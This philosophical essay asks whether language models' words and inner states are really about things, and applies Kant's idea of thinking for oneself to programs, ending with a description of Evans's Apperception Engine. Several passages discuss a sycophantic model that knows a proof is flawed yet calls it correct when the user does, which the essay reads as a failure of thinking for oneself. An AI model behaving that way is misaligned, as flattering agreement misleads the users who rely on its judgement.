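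Pepp's answer is simpler but also covers a parrot that has learned to say "Paris is the capital of France". It isn't absurd to hold that the parrot's *words* refer to Paris, as the words on a recording do, but nobody would conclude that the parrot has views about France. Emma Borg holds that language models' words likewise have content, because of their links to the linguistic community, while the models themselves lack original intentionality. Ordinary grammar makes this distinction easy to miss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages readers to treat ChatGPT as an intentional speaker.

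### Printing presses that coin new names

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call their version of this view *bibliotechnism*. They treat a language model as a cultural technology, like a printing press. The model's output is meaningful, but only because it inherits meaning from text that people wrote.

Unlike a printing press, though, a language model apparently can introduce names. Suppose a user asks a model to draw a plan of an imaginary new district of Paris using keyboard characters. The model labels one row of dashes "Rue Lumen" and later remarks that Rue Lumen runs too close to the river. Nobody who wrote the training text used that name for that row of dashes, so the model can't have inherited the reference. Lederman and Mahowald raised this problem themselves, and their examples include parts of such drawings. Their solution, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance, is that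 a model has whatever beliefs and intentions best explain its behavior, which can include the intention to name something. Pepp suggests that a model might need only a more basic capacity to have a particular thing in mind.

Lederman and Mahowald's solution works, but it gives up much of the comparison they started with, since nobody explains a printing press by what it intends. A critic who wants to locate all the meaning in people can turn instead to Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words have meaning through their place in shared practices. On this account, only people decide whether a model's output is correct and answer for it, and what the output counts for depends on what they do with it. "Rue Lumen" would then become a street name when the user accepted it as one. Fenoglio thinks no increase in capability would change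 this, because a model lacks the position needed to commit itself to a claim. It would have to be somebody whom others can challenge and hold to account.

That seems right about responsibility but less convincing about reference. Suppose two programs divide the work on the plan, and one tells the other to move Rue Lumen north. The other moves the right row of dashes before any person has read anything. Something connected the name to that row of dashes, and human acceptance came too late to do so. Fenoglio could reply that successful coordination isn't yet meaning, but then the disagreement is about how much "meaning" should cover. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the missing position.

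### A place in a web of concepts

On *conceptual-role* theories, a word or concept gets its meaning from its relations to other words or concepts, rather than from a link to the thing it stands for. This avoids the search for a link between "Paris" and the city. Grasping "Paris" means being able to infer that anyone in Paris is in France, that the mayor of Paris runs a city, and countless similar things.

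Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this approach for language models in 2022. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and that "justice" doesn't refer to a clear object either. In their view, these words get their meaning from their connections with other concepts. Human writing is full of evidence about such connections, so a model could learn them from text.

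The theory works best for words such as "and" and "or". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meaning of a logical connective consists entirely in the structure it belongs to, so a model that has learned that structure may have the connective's whole meaning. This would also explain why it was hard to say what is missing from a program that fully grasps the rules for zero.

"Paris" is a less favourable case for conceptual-role theory. A distant planet could have a city exactly like Paris, whose inhabitants also call it "Paris" and write the same sentences about it. The word would have the same connections with other words on both planets, but their "Paris" wouldn't be about our city. The connections between concepts therefore don't determine which planet they describe. Ned Block, who invented Blockhead and developed conceptual-role theory, wondered whether conceptual role *is* content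 or only helps to determine it.

Millière and Buckner list other difficulties. If every connection contributes to a word's meaning, then learning that Paris has twenty districts changes what you mean by "Paris", and by "France" and "Europe". No two people would mean quite the same thing by a word. It is also unclear how relations among symbols could determine what would make a sentence true.

For language models, the most pressing question is whether the connections in the network are inferences or mere associations. "Paris" often occurs near "romantic", but it doesn't follow that Paris is romantic. Inference, unlike association, has standards, so if you accept that someone is in Paris, you *ought* to accept that they are in France. To make inferences, a model would have to do more than follow the frequency of words, and whether models do so depends partly on how they work inside. Block's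 version of the theory also required concepts to link sensory input to behaviour. A person's concept of Paris helps them recognise the city from the train and find their way to the hotel, whereas a model that only exchanges text has nothing straightforwardly comparable.

### Frogs, flies and bees

The remaining approach starts with inner states rather than words. A representation must carry information that the system uses, and it must also be able to be wrong. The second requirement is the one that needs explaining.

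The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. When a fly passes, a state arises in the frog's nervous system and its tongue shoots out. A passing bee sometimes causes the same state. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. The same reasoning rules out error in every case, because anything that causes the state becomes part of what the state is about.

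Many philosophers solve this problem by appealing to *function*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. Similarly, the frog's state has the function of detecting flies because frogs whose detectors found flies ate and reproduced. When a bee triggers that state, it is a false alarm. A detector can have its function without being accurate. If an animal flees at every rustle, its alarm is about predators even though most rustles have other causes. Learning, like evolution, can give a state its function.

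Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this theory to language models. A state inside a model is about Paris in its own right if it carries information about Paris and training selected it for carrying that information. The model gets its information indirectly, through people who have had contact with the city, but so does anyone who has only read about Paris. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model is quite different from an animal because it depends entirely on such second-hand links.

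Selection is the harder condition to meet. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. If the text is a novel in which the French government has moved to Lyon, "Lyon" is the right prediction for the capital of France. Post-training brings in a different standard, because people judge the model's answers, and their instructions include favouring truthful ones. A model that puts the French government in Lyon now does badly because the government is actually in Paris. States that help the model give true answers about Paris persist because they carry information about Paris, so tracking Paris becomes their function. When such a state leads to a false answer, the model has misrepresented the city.

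More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that pretraining alone may be enough in a few narrow domains. For example, a model that learns to predict moves in a board game may do best by keeping track of the board. In 2023 they also thought that a prompt containing several correct examples could give a model's states a function for the length of one conversation, even though the weights stay the same.

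Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this history of selection is borrowed, because it is the human raters who have the connection with the world. A frog goes hungry when its detector fails, but a model that makes a mistake about Paris gets a low mark from a rater. On Cojocariu's view, grounding begins with a creature's own encounters. A child meets cats before learning the word "cat", and the word then attaches to that experience.

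The rater's position as go-between doesn't seem to stop the model's states from being about Paris, since a geography teacher has the same position for a pupil who has never left home. A more serious problem is that raters reward what they believe to be true. Paris is further north than Montreal, but if most raters assumed the opposite because Montreal is colder, training would favour the false answer. So perhaps the function of the model's states is to track what raters accept rather than the facts about Paris. Philosophers have the same difficulty in deciding the function of the frog's detector, which might be to find flies, food or small dark moving things. The problem is smaller when the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when software checks a calculation.

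The theory also has the odd consequence that two identical networks can differ in whether their states are about anything. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of a man. Suppose random numbers similarly produced a network with exactly the weights of a post-trained model. The random network would answer every question about Paris just as the original does, but on this theory its states would be about nothing, because nothing had selected them. Functionalists will find this hard to accept, since the two networks have the same organisation. Defenders of the theory can answer that the state that responds to Paris in the random network has no function, so it would not be a mistake for that state to respond to Lyon.

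### Why a camera or a body isn't the answer

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model does not need to see Paris or walk around in it to connect the word "Paris" with the city, because post-training can establish that connection in a model that handles only text. They also argue that neither ability would be enough to establish it.

CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, shows why pictures aren't enough to establish what a model's words are about. Training moved the vectors for each image and its own caption closer together and pushed those for mismatched pairs apart. If the data included a photograph of the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas with the caption "Paris", training would reward CLIP for matching them, because its task was to pair each image with the caption it came with, even if that caption named the wrong city.

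Coelho Mollo and Millière take the point further with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings from millions of people with the implant. Its recordings of Parisian sights and sounds would be far richer than any text, but it would still be predicting recordings, as a language model predicts text. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the network and the language model differ in how much information they get about the world, and that neither has direct contact with it.

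As for bodies, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot that carries out requests such as "bring me an apple". A language model breaks the request down into steps, and other software moves the robot. Nobody adjusted the language model's weights according to whether the apple arrived, so the robot's movements did not affect what the model's states were selected for. By contrast, another experiment trained a program in a virtual room by rewarding it for picking up the object that matched an unfamiliar name, such as "dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this program's states were about the objects in its virtual world.

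So a body can matter, but only if success and failure in the world shape the system. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, come much closer to meeting this condition, because their training combines perception, action and success. The case that inner states are about something, as the frog's are, is therefore stronger for such a robot than for a chatbot, though it applies more to the robot's states about cups and drawers than to any about Paris.

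### Conscious copying

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even having experiences and aims would not be enough to give a program's words meaning. Someone who can't read Egyptian hieroglyphs can still carefully copy an inscription. Like the man in the Chinese Room, the copier is conscious and has a goal but doesn't know what the signs mean, though an Egyptologist could read them.

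Krzanowski concludes that meaning requires commitment to the truth of what one represents. A system must have beliefs that can be right or wrong *for the system itself*, and must be able to respond to reasons and recognise its own mistakes. He thinks current language models meet none of these conditions, because they optimise probabilities.

The example supports the point about consciousness, but the copier still has some original intentionality. They think about the bird they have just drawn and the snake that comes next, and these thoughts can be wrong. They lack knowledge of Egyptian writing, but their goal doesn't require any. The case would be different for someone who was trying to tell people how to get to Paris and changed the directions when travellers got lost.

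Krzanowski also considers the reply that models inherit meaning from human language. He answers that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense, so fluency is no sign of meaning. That is true, but the causal-historical theory already explains how such a model differs from one trained on ordinary text, since only ordinary text has a causal chain leading back to Paris. A model's use of probabilities also doesn't imply that it is indifferent to truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that post-training gives it a standard of truth, and Krzanowski mostly just asserts that human feedback can't do this.

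### Derived or original

All these theories accept that when a language model prints "Paris is the capital of France", the sentence has at least derived intentionality, but they disagree about whether it could have more than that.

| What makes "Paris" about Paris | What a language model could have |
|---|---|
| A speaker's communicative intent | Derived intentionality only, unless models can have such intentions |
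| A chain of uses back to the first naming | Derived intentionality for its words, with no verdict on its inner states |
| Inheritance from human text, with intentions for new names | Derived for "Paris", but original for "Rue Lumen" if intentions best explain the model's behaviour |
| A shared practice in which speakers answer for what they say | Derived only, at any level of capability |
| A place in a web of concepts | Original, if the model has real inferential connections and these are enough for meaning |
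| A history that selected inner states for tracking the city | Original, for states with that history |

The theory based on function offers the best case for original intentionality, because it explains how a state could be wrong and what evidence would count. To show that a model's state is about Paris, we would have to show that it carries information about Paris, that the model uses that information, and that training favoured the state because it carries that information. But this sort of original intentionality does not require understanding. Some neurons in the brain's visual system have the function of detecting edges, and no one thinks that those neurons understand what an edge is. Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly do not claim that language models understand anything.

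They also warn that a model's states may not be about the same things as its words. A model's history is very different from ours, and training might have favoured a state that tracks some mixture of capital cities, tourist destinations and settings for novels. That state would be about the mixture and could misrepresent it, but no human word would name the mixture, and "Paris" would be only a rough translation.

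## Kant on thinking for oneself, and the case that machines cannot

Even if a program's states really were about Paris, or about line six of a proof, the program might still have taken its opinions from somebody else, like a pupil who repeats the teacher's verdict. Kant's *An Answer to the Question: What is Enlightenment?* (1784) is the classic account of what such a pupil fails to do. He wrote it for a Berlin monthly in which, according to Proops's *Kant on Enlightenment*, a clergyman defending religious marriage had complained that people should say what enlightenment is before they start enlightening anyone.

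### Minority and its guardians

Kant defined enlightenment as our emergence from self-incurred *minority*, the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. In law a minor needs a guardian, and Kant thought that most adults had chosen to have one too. Their minority is self-incurred because they have enough understanding but lack the resolution and courage to use it. They rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor to choose their diet, and they needn't think as long as they can pay.

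Kant argues that the guardians who think for other people encourage them to stay dependent. He compares these guardians to people who keep a toddler in a walking cart and warn it about the dangers of walking alone. The child would learn to walk after a few falls, but the warning usually scares it out of trying. Rules and formulas have a similar effect on adults, who can apply them without thinking. Kant therefore expected few people to escape this dependence on their own, but he thought the public as a whole would almost inevitably enlighten itself if its rulers let people publish their arguments.

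Proops points out that Kant described two different failings. A child in a walking cart isn't really walking, while a child on leading strings, the reins adults used to steer toddlers from behind, does walk but goes where somebody else wants. A pupil who copies "valid" from the answer book is like the child in the cart. One who can check a proof, but checks only the lines the teacher points to, is like the child on leading strings.

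Two years later, in an essay on what it means to orient oneself in thinking, Kant defined thinking for oneself as looking for the highest test of truth in one's own reason. The test is whether your ground for accepting something could be a universal principle for using reason. Believing a proof because a famous mathematician signed it fails this test, because you would then have to accept every proof with a famous signature, even if two of them contradicted each other. In section 40 of the third *Critique* (1790), Kant listed three maxims: think for yourself, think from the position of everyone else, and always think consistently. The second maxim shows that he didn't want people who think for themselves to ignore others.

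### Parts of a machine

Kant distinguished the *public* use of reason, in which someone addresses the reading public as a scholar, from the *private* use, in which someone carries out the duties of a post. The terms are confusing, because a civil servant at work is making private use of reason. Kant held that public use must always be free, but that rulers may restrict private use. An officer on duty must obey orders, but he may publish an article about the army's mistakes. A clergyman must teach his church's creed to his congregation, but he may criticise it in print. If he finds that the creed contradicts the core of religion, he should resign. On duty, each of them is a passive "part of the machine", by which Kant meant the state.

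Kant mentions machines again in the last sentence of the essay. He predicts that people who are free to think will gradually become able to act freely, and that even governments will eventually see an advantage in respecting their subjects' dignity, because a human being is by then "more than a machine". Proops takes this as an allusion to Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French doctor whose book *Man a Machine* had argued that people are only machines. The phrase is not an argument against thinking machines, because Kant assumes here that a machine falls short of a free person and gives his reasons only later.

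The distinction between public and private use bears on the proof case because the company's instructions give the program something like a post. An officer who obeys on duty may still think for himself. By the same reasoning, a program that followed its instructions and only polished the wording might not be in minority, and one that contradicted them might still be. Kant would judge whether the officer thinks for himself by what he writes off duty. But a program in service is never off duty, so it always writes on someone else's behalf and never, in Kant's phrase, "in his own person". This may reflect the program's situation rather than its abilities, since a man whose master never let him publish could still think for himself.

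### Applying the definition to a program

Kant's definition presupposes that a minor has an understanding of his own. By "understanding" he meant a capacity to form concepts and make judgements, and whether a program has one is more or less what Searle and his critics disagreed about. If Searle is right, a program is no more a minor than a book is. It would belong on Kant's list of guardians, which includes a book, because a user who pastes in a proof and accepts the reply is relying on the program in place of his own understanding. If functionalists are right, a program could have an understanding, though it would have formed its concepts from other people's writing. That wouldn't disqualify it from thinking for itself, since everyone starts by taking over the opinions of parents and teachers, as Willaschek (2023) notes in *Kant und das Projekt der Aufklärung heute*. People become enlightened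 by gaining enough distance from these opinions to ask what supports them, and then keeping only those with good support.

Some of the direction a program receives is easy to remove. We can delete the company's and the user's statements that the proof is correct and run the program again. If it objects to line six either way, those statements weren't steering it. We can't remove its training this way, because only random weights would be left. Schulting, in *Maturity, Freedom of Thought and Emancipation*, describes people who have absorbed other people's norms so completely that they mistake an external authority for their own inner voice. Schulting calls such a person an automaton that parrots what others think, and post-training could well do the same to a program.

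But we can't remove a person's upbringing either. Kant thought children need constraint, and he asked in his lectures on education how a teacher can use it to cultivate freedom. If constraint could never lead to freedom, no child would grow up to think independently. The better question is whether a program can criticise what its training gave it. Researchers could train a model on textbooks that say you may always divide both sides of an equation by the same expression, and then let it derive 1 = 2. A model that gave up the rule would still rely on a standard of consistency it got from training, but so would a pupil who realised the textbook was wrong.

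Courage is harder to attribute to a program. Suppose a sycophantic model finds the gap in the proof when asked neutrally, but calls the proof correct when the user does. Like Kant's timid adults, it has the ability and fails to use it. But a coward is afraid of something, and there is no sign that the model fears annoying the user. It agrees because its developers rewarded agreement. In Proops's account of Kant's later views, minority can also be natural, as in children, or imposed by others, as when Prussian law prevented women from speaking for themselves in legal affairs. These people aren't to blame for their minority, so Kant's word "unenlightened" doesn't apply to them. The model's minority, if it has one, would also be imposed, in its case by its developers.

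A company could instruct its program to "have the courage to use your own understanding." The program might then contradict users more often, but only because the company told it to. Proops raises a similar puzzle about people, since someone who thinks for himself merely because Kant said so isn't thinking for himself. Kant's solution was that a formula does no harm if you have first thought it through. That works for people, but it is unclear what would show that a program had thought an instruction through rather than merely received it.

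Writers who apply Kant's essay to computers often worry more about the people who use them than about the machines. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, discusses OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About ten thousand AI agents produced it in 88 hours, along with 616,000 lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages of the written version. Gamburd adds "a machine that proves for me" to Kant's list of guardians, and distinguishes a demonstration, which shows somebody why a theorem is true, from a certificate, which establishes only that it is true. People can rely on a machine in this way whether or not it thinks, just as they can rely on a book, which is one of the guardians Kant lists.

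### The turnspit

Kant's main argument against the freedom of machines is in the second *Critique*. Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), was replying to philosophers who said that an action is free if its causes are inside the agent. By that standard, he objected, a clock is free because it moves its own hands. He called the idea a "wretched subterfuge" and argued as follows:

1. Everything that happens in time follows necessarily from what happened before.
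2. The past is no longer in anyone's power.
3. So if earlier states determine an action, the agent has no power over it at the moment of acting.
4. It makes no difference whether those states were outside the agent or inside, or whether they were movements of matter or ideas.
5. So a being whose only freedom is that its own ideas move it is no freer than a turnspit, a kitchen device that goes on turning the roast after someone has wound it up.

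Kant called a thing moved by matter an *automaton materiale* and, borrowing Leibniz's term, one moved by ideas an *automaton spirituale*. Step 4 is the important one for programs. An AI agent can work all night without anyone touching it, and the immediate causes of each action may all be in its weights, notes and files. To Kant, this would be the freedom of a turnspit. More complicated inner workings would only lengthen the chain of causes.

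If people had no better freedom than this, Kant wrote, they would be like the mechanical figures of Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century inventor whose automata included a flute player. Self-consciousness would make such a figure a "thinking automaton", but its sense of acting spontaneously would be an illusion, because the first cause of its movements would be in someone else's hands. Unlike Searle, then, Kant was willing to describe an automaton as thinking, but he denied that its thinking would make it free.

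This argument is about actions, but the verdict on line six is a judgement. Kant connects the two in a sentence Schulting quotes from the 1786 essay, which says that freedom in thinking means subjecting reason only to laws that it gives itself. This can't mean that a free thinker could have reached any verdict. A mathematician who sees the gap can't help judging that the proof fails, and we don't think her any less independent for it. Her judgement is free in Kant's sense if reason requires it, but not if she reaches it only because her teacher did.

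### Hui's test

Yuk Hui, a philosopher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, applies Kant's ideas to current systems in *Kant Machine* (2026). According to Roome's *Book Review* (2026), Hui thinks Kant offers a middle way between programs that follow explicit rules, in the tradition of Descartes, and networks that learn from data, in the tradition of Hume. Hui also proposes a Kantian Moral Test of whether a machine can be moral, which requires it to give the moral law to itself. A moral version of Turing's game would test only whether the machine can imitate a person talking about right and wrong.

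Hui believes that current systems fail to think for themselves. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), a summary of a magazine interview, attributes a stronger view to him, that a machine by definition cannot have moral autonomy because it always follows rules that someone else imposed on it. Hui thinks machines are becoming more like organisms, but not more human. A clock stops if you remove a gear, but a spider that loses two legs recovers its balance and walks on, and machines that adjust themselves through feedback increasingly behave like the spider.

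If machines lack autonomy by definition, there is no point in testing them for it. Lucas's position has the same difficulty, because he said that anything with a mind of its own would no longer be a machine in the relevant sense. We can grant Hui this definition of "machine" and still ask whether a sufficiently advanced program would fit it.

It is also unclear how anyone could tell who passes the test. A cashier who gives the right change on principle behaves just like one who does it because of the camera. Kant wrote that we can't hope to find freedom among the events we observe, so a test that required observing it would fail people too. León, in *Kant and the Question of Moral Judgment*, gave AI systems moral dilemmas and concluded that their actions are amoral because programmers set their ends. That may be so, but answers to dilemmas can't establish where a system's ends came from.

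### Lee's reply: whose goal is it?

In *The Thinking Machine*, Lee (2026) criticises Hui for making too much of *recursivity*, the way a process returns to its own results. Lee reads Hui as arguing that feedback leads to learning, learning to reflection, and reflection to the possibility of technical autonomy. Lee objects that these are different processes that resemble each other only in form. A thermostat responds to a temperature it helped produce, and a language model predicts each token from text that includes its own earlier tokens, but neither process explains why a goal is worth pursuing.

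A very simple case of training illustrates Lee's point. Suppose a system has one adjustable number, w, and its designer wants w to be 20. The designer defines the loss as (w − 20)², and at each step the training procedure replaces w with

w − 0.1 × 2(w − 20)

If w starts at 10, it becomes 12, then 13.6, then 14.88, and keeps getting closer to 20. If the designer changes the target from 20 to 5, the same procedure moves w towards 5. No step evaluates the choice of target. The designer could add a second procedure that adjusts the target, but that procedure would need its own criterion, which the designer would also have to supply.

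Lee concludes that feedback remains heteronomous if it serves a goal fixed from outside, however often the process repeats. The same goes for a machine that checks its plans against Kant's *categorical imperative*, the principle that you should act only on rules you could will everyone to follow. If a programmer installed the principle, the machine hasn't given it to itself. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that a system could be aligned with Kantian ethics without being a moral agent. This is compatible with Lee's conclusion, because a system can act as a principle requires without being its source.

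Lee is right that repetition doesn't make a goal one's own. But the goal that shaped a system need not be the only goal the system can consider. Natural selection favours having offspring, yet it produced people who can decide not to have any. Similarly, training might produce a network that evaluates goals, including those its developers chose. Lee could answer that the network's standards also came from outside. That is also true of people. A woman whose parents taught her to be honest doesn't lack autonomy for that reason, if she can examine the principle and accept it as right. If examining and accepting a standard is enough for her, Lee needs to explain why a program couldn't do the same.

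Lee says that a learning system can't *authorise* its objective, but doesn't say exactly what authorising would involve. Lee ends the essay by asking whether a machine could change the conditions of its own development. So Lee gives a good argument that neither complexity nor feedback is enough for autonomy, but doesn't prove that no machine could be autonomous.

### Hanna's Kantbots

In *On the Impossibility of Kantbots* (2025), Hanna claims to prove that there could never be a "Kantbot", a conscious and intelligent digital computing system that equals or exceeds everything Kant achieved in science and philosophy. Hanna calls the idea "nonsense on stilts" and gives ten reasons against it. The main one is that consciousness and intelligence are the form of a whole living animal in its surroundings. Looking for them in the brain alone is like looking for a university in its administration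 building. Since a computer isn't alive, Hanna concludes that it can have neither.

Hanna's first two reasons assume that only animals can be conscious or have the capacities that make up human intelligence, which someone who believes in Kantbots would deny. We know of no intelligent beings that aren't animals, apart from the disputed case of computers, but that doesn't show there can't be any. Before 1783 nobody knew of a way for people to fly without wings, and then the Montgolfier brothers flew a balloon. Kant did connect mind with life, as Hanna's quotations show, but he called the moral law the supreme law of *rational beings*, and didn't restrict it to human animals. Being alive isn't enough for autonomy in his sense either, since spiders are alive but not autonomous.

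Some of Hanna's other reasons concern what computers can do, so we can check them. Hanna says that no digital system can turn false inputs into true outputs. But in the proof case, the user falsely claims that a proof is valid, and the program correctly replies that it isn't. Hanna could reply that the program only rearranged truths from its training data, but the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations produced a theorem that wasn't in their training data. Hanna also argues that Kant could pretend to be a computer but a computer can't, because nothing can pretend to be what it already is. By the same logic, a chatbot might pretend to be human and Kant couldn't have, so this difference isn't evidence that the computer lacks intelligence.

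Hanna's last reason, which is closer to Lee's argument, is that every computer depends on a framework of meanings and social practices that people provide and that it can't provide for itself. This is a fair description of language models, which learned from human writing. But no individual person invented the language they think in either, so the contrast is between a computer and humanity as a whole. A better comparison with humanity would be a community of programs that developed its own language and practices.

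### Why people and not machines?

The turnspit argument seems to apply to people too, since they also act in time, and Kant accepted this. He wrote that if we knew all of a man's motives and everything that could influence him, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and the man would still be free. So predictability can't be what distinguishes a person from a turnspit.

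Kant based the difference on a distinction between how things appear to us and how they are in themselves. He held that time belongs only to appearances. A thief, considered as an appearance, could not have done otherwise, because earlier events determined the theft. But the thief as he is in himself isn't in time, so earlier events don't determine him, and he is subject only to laws that he gives himself through reason. Kant thought the moral law entitles us to believe in this freedom, though he didn't claim that we can observe or explain it. The thief feels in his conscience that he ought not to have stolen, even if he blames a bad habit, and this would make no sense unless he could have left the money alone.

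That gives Kant a reason to call people free, but not a reason to say that machines aren't. The thief differs from a turnspit because he is aware of an obligation. The contrast between appearances and things in themselves can't be what separates them, because in Kant's theory it isn't limited to people. The turnspit argument doesn't address whether a program could be aware of an obligation. A model's remarks about its conscience would be poor evidence, because models are trained on so much human writing about conscience. Still, a lack of good evidence for such awareness in present programs doesn't show that it is impossible in any program.

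A Kantian might say that programs can't be free because people made them. Kant faced a similar problem, since he believed that God made people. He answered that God creates things as they are in themselves, not their actions in time, so being created doesn't make us less free. This answer doesn't apply to programs, because engineers work in time and set up the mechanism from which the program's later behaviour follows.

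But so do parents. Conception and upbringing are events in time, and Kant admitted in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that we can't comprehend how a physical process could produce a free being. He still thought we must regard children as free beings whom their parents brought into the world. So he couldn't deny that a program is free just because we can't comprehend how its freedom would arise. He would need to show that programs, unlike children, never become subject to the moral law.

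People who cannot believe in a timeless self can say that nobody is free, or agree with *compatibilists* that a choice can be free even if earlier causes determined it. Neither view implies that every person is free and no machine could be.

### Reasons that anyone can follow

Someone who rejects Kant's metaphysics can still use his account of thinking for oneself, but scholars disagree about how much that account demands. Proops reads Kant as asking us to form beliefs from our own insight into the grounds for them rather than from what others say. Since Kant allowed that reliable reports can give us knowledge of historical facts, such as a famous man's death, Proops limits the demand to matters that reason can settle without observation, including mathematics and morals.

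Willaschek argues that thinking for oneself means following reasons that anyone can follow. Radical opponents of vaccination have the courage to defy authority, but in Willaschek's view they don't think for themselves, because their reasons convince only one another. Kant had doubts about smallpox inoculation too, but he could explain them to people who didn't share them. On this reading, laypeople may rely on experts, and they need special reasons to reject an established theory, not to accept it. Fleischacker, in *La Ilustración de Kant*, similarly holds that Kant was attacking blind religious faith and left a legitimate role for testimony.

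Willaschek's reading makes it easier, in one important respect, for a machine to count as thinking for itself. If the quality of the reasons matters and their origin doesn't, then it doesn't count against the program that it learned about division by zero from textbooks, or that its developers rewarded it for catching errors. Anyone who knows some algebra can check the program's explanation of the gap. Courage also matters less, since Willaschek thinks Kant was misleading when he blamed minority on a lack of courage alone.

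Thinking for oneself takes more than giving a correct explanation. A hand-written proof checker can print a reason that anyone can follow, but it doesn't follow reasons itself. Following a reason means judging as you do *because* of it, and Willaschek adds that you must also know what kind of reason a particular claim requires. Knowing that takes judgement, which Kant thought people could practise but not learn from rules.

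We can test for some of this in the proof case. A program that follows reasons should withdraw its objection if the user supplies the missing condition, but not if he merely says that he is a professor. Kant's maxim of consistency implies that it should judge the same step the same way in every conversation. His maxim of thinking from everyone else's position implies that it should consider why the user found line six convincing, and it might discover that he had assumed, without saying so, that a and b differ. A sycophantic program takes up only the user's position, whereas Kant wanted people to weigh many opinions without handing their judgement over to any one person.

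Proops's reading is more demanding here, because mathematics is one of the subjects in which Kant, at least in some of his lectures, ruled out relying on testimony. The program would have to grasp why dividing by zero fails, not just recall that textbooks forbid it. Researchers would have to look inside the program as well as question it to find out which it does. Both readings require the program to judge by a standard that it holds as its own, but neither requires a living body or a self outside time. The computer scientist Richard Evans has tried to build a machine that sets its own rules.

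## The Kantian case that a machine could give itself rules

*The Apperception Engine* (Evans, 2022) treats the first half of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) as a design for a machine that a programmer can follow. On this reading, Kant asks what any system, human or not, must do to experience objects. This question comes before the more familiar question of when a belief counts as knowledge. A robot with a camera receives a grid of coloured dots many times a second, and nothing marks which dots belong to a cup and which to the table behind it. Until the robot has worked out that there is a cup, it can't have any belief about the cup, even a false one. Evans therefore regards aboutness as an achievement that needs explaining.

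### One world out of many impressions

For Kant, an *intuition* is a representation of one particular thing, or of a feature it has at a particular moment, such as the dirtiness of this jumper now. A *concept* is general, so "dirty" applies to a laptop as well as to the jumper. A *judgement* combines concepts, as in "some jumpers are dirty" or "clothes get dirty if you roll in mud", and only judgements can be true or false.

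Kant thought that intuitions don't arrive already arranged into a world. Someone standing close to a large house sees the door first and then the roof, although both exist at the same time. Someone who sees a clean jumper and later sees it dirty also has one impression after another, but this time something has changed. The order of the impressions isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. On Evans's reading, people can treat the jumper as having changed only because they have a rule that explains the change, such as that mud makes clothes dirty. Other scholars think people need only believe that such a rule exists. Evans points out that a program that has found the rule can also use it to predict what comes next.

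The *unity of apperception* is Kant's name for the way all these impressions and judgements belong to one point of view on one world. The mind must produce this unity by making rules, and it may make any rules that achieve it. Evans compares this with Kant's ethics, which lets people adopt any principle that everyone could adopt. Evans also holds that to have experience is to have unified one's intuitions, so a program that did this would have experience by definition. People who think experience must feel like something will reject the definition, but they can still ask whether such a program would have thoughts about objects.

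### How the Apperception Engine works

Evans and several colleagues built a program on this plan and named it the Apperception Engine. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, describe how it works:

1. The program receives a sequence of sensor readings, such as "sensor a is off", some of which may be missing. The researchers also tell it which readings exclude each other, for example that a sensor can't be both on and off.
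2. It chooses a vocabulary for its theory. This may include objects, properties and relations that no sensor has reported. It tries small vocabularies first.
3. It searches for starting facts and rules that reproduce every reading. The rules must be general, so none of them can mention a particular object. A fact stays true until an incompatible one replaces it.
4. It rejects any theory that lacks unity. Some chain of relations must link every object to every other. Every property must belong to a set of alternatives, as "on" and "off" do. The facts at each moment must be consistent, and causal rules must link each moment to the next.
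5. When time runs out, it returns the cheapest theory it has found, where the cost is the number of starting facts plus the number of terms in the rules.

The simplest example has two sensors, a and b, and ten moments. Six of the twenty readings are missing. One theory explains the other fourteen by inventing a third sensor, c, and placing all three in a ring, so that b is to the right of a, c is to the right of b, and a is to the right of c. At the start, a and b are on and c is off. The theory has two rules:

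- If a sensor is on, its right-hand neighbour will be on at the next moment.
- If a sensor is off, its right-hand neighbour will be off at the next moment.

| Moment | Reading of a | Reading of b | Theory: a | Theory: b | Theory: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missing | missing | on | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | on | on | off |
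| 5 | missing | on | off | on | on |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | on |
| 7 | on | on | on | on | off |
| 8 | off | on | off | on | on |
| 9 | on | missing | on | off | on |
| 10 | missing | missing | on | on | off |

The ring links all the objects, and each sensor is always either on or off. A single "off" travels round the ring, which accounts for every reading. The theory also fills the six gaps, including the final moment, which it predicts.

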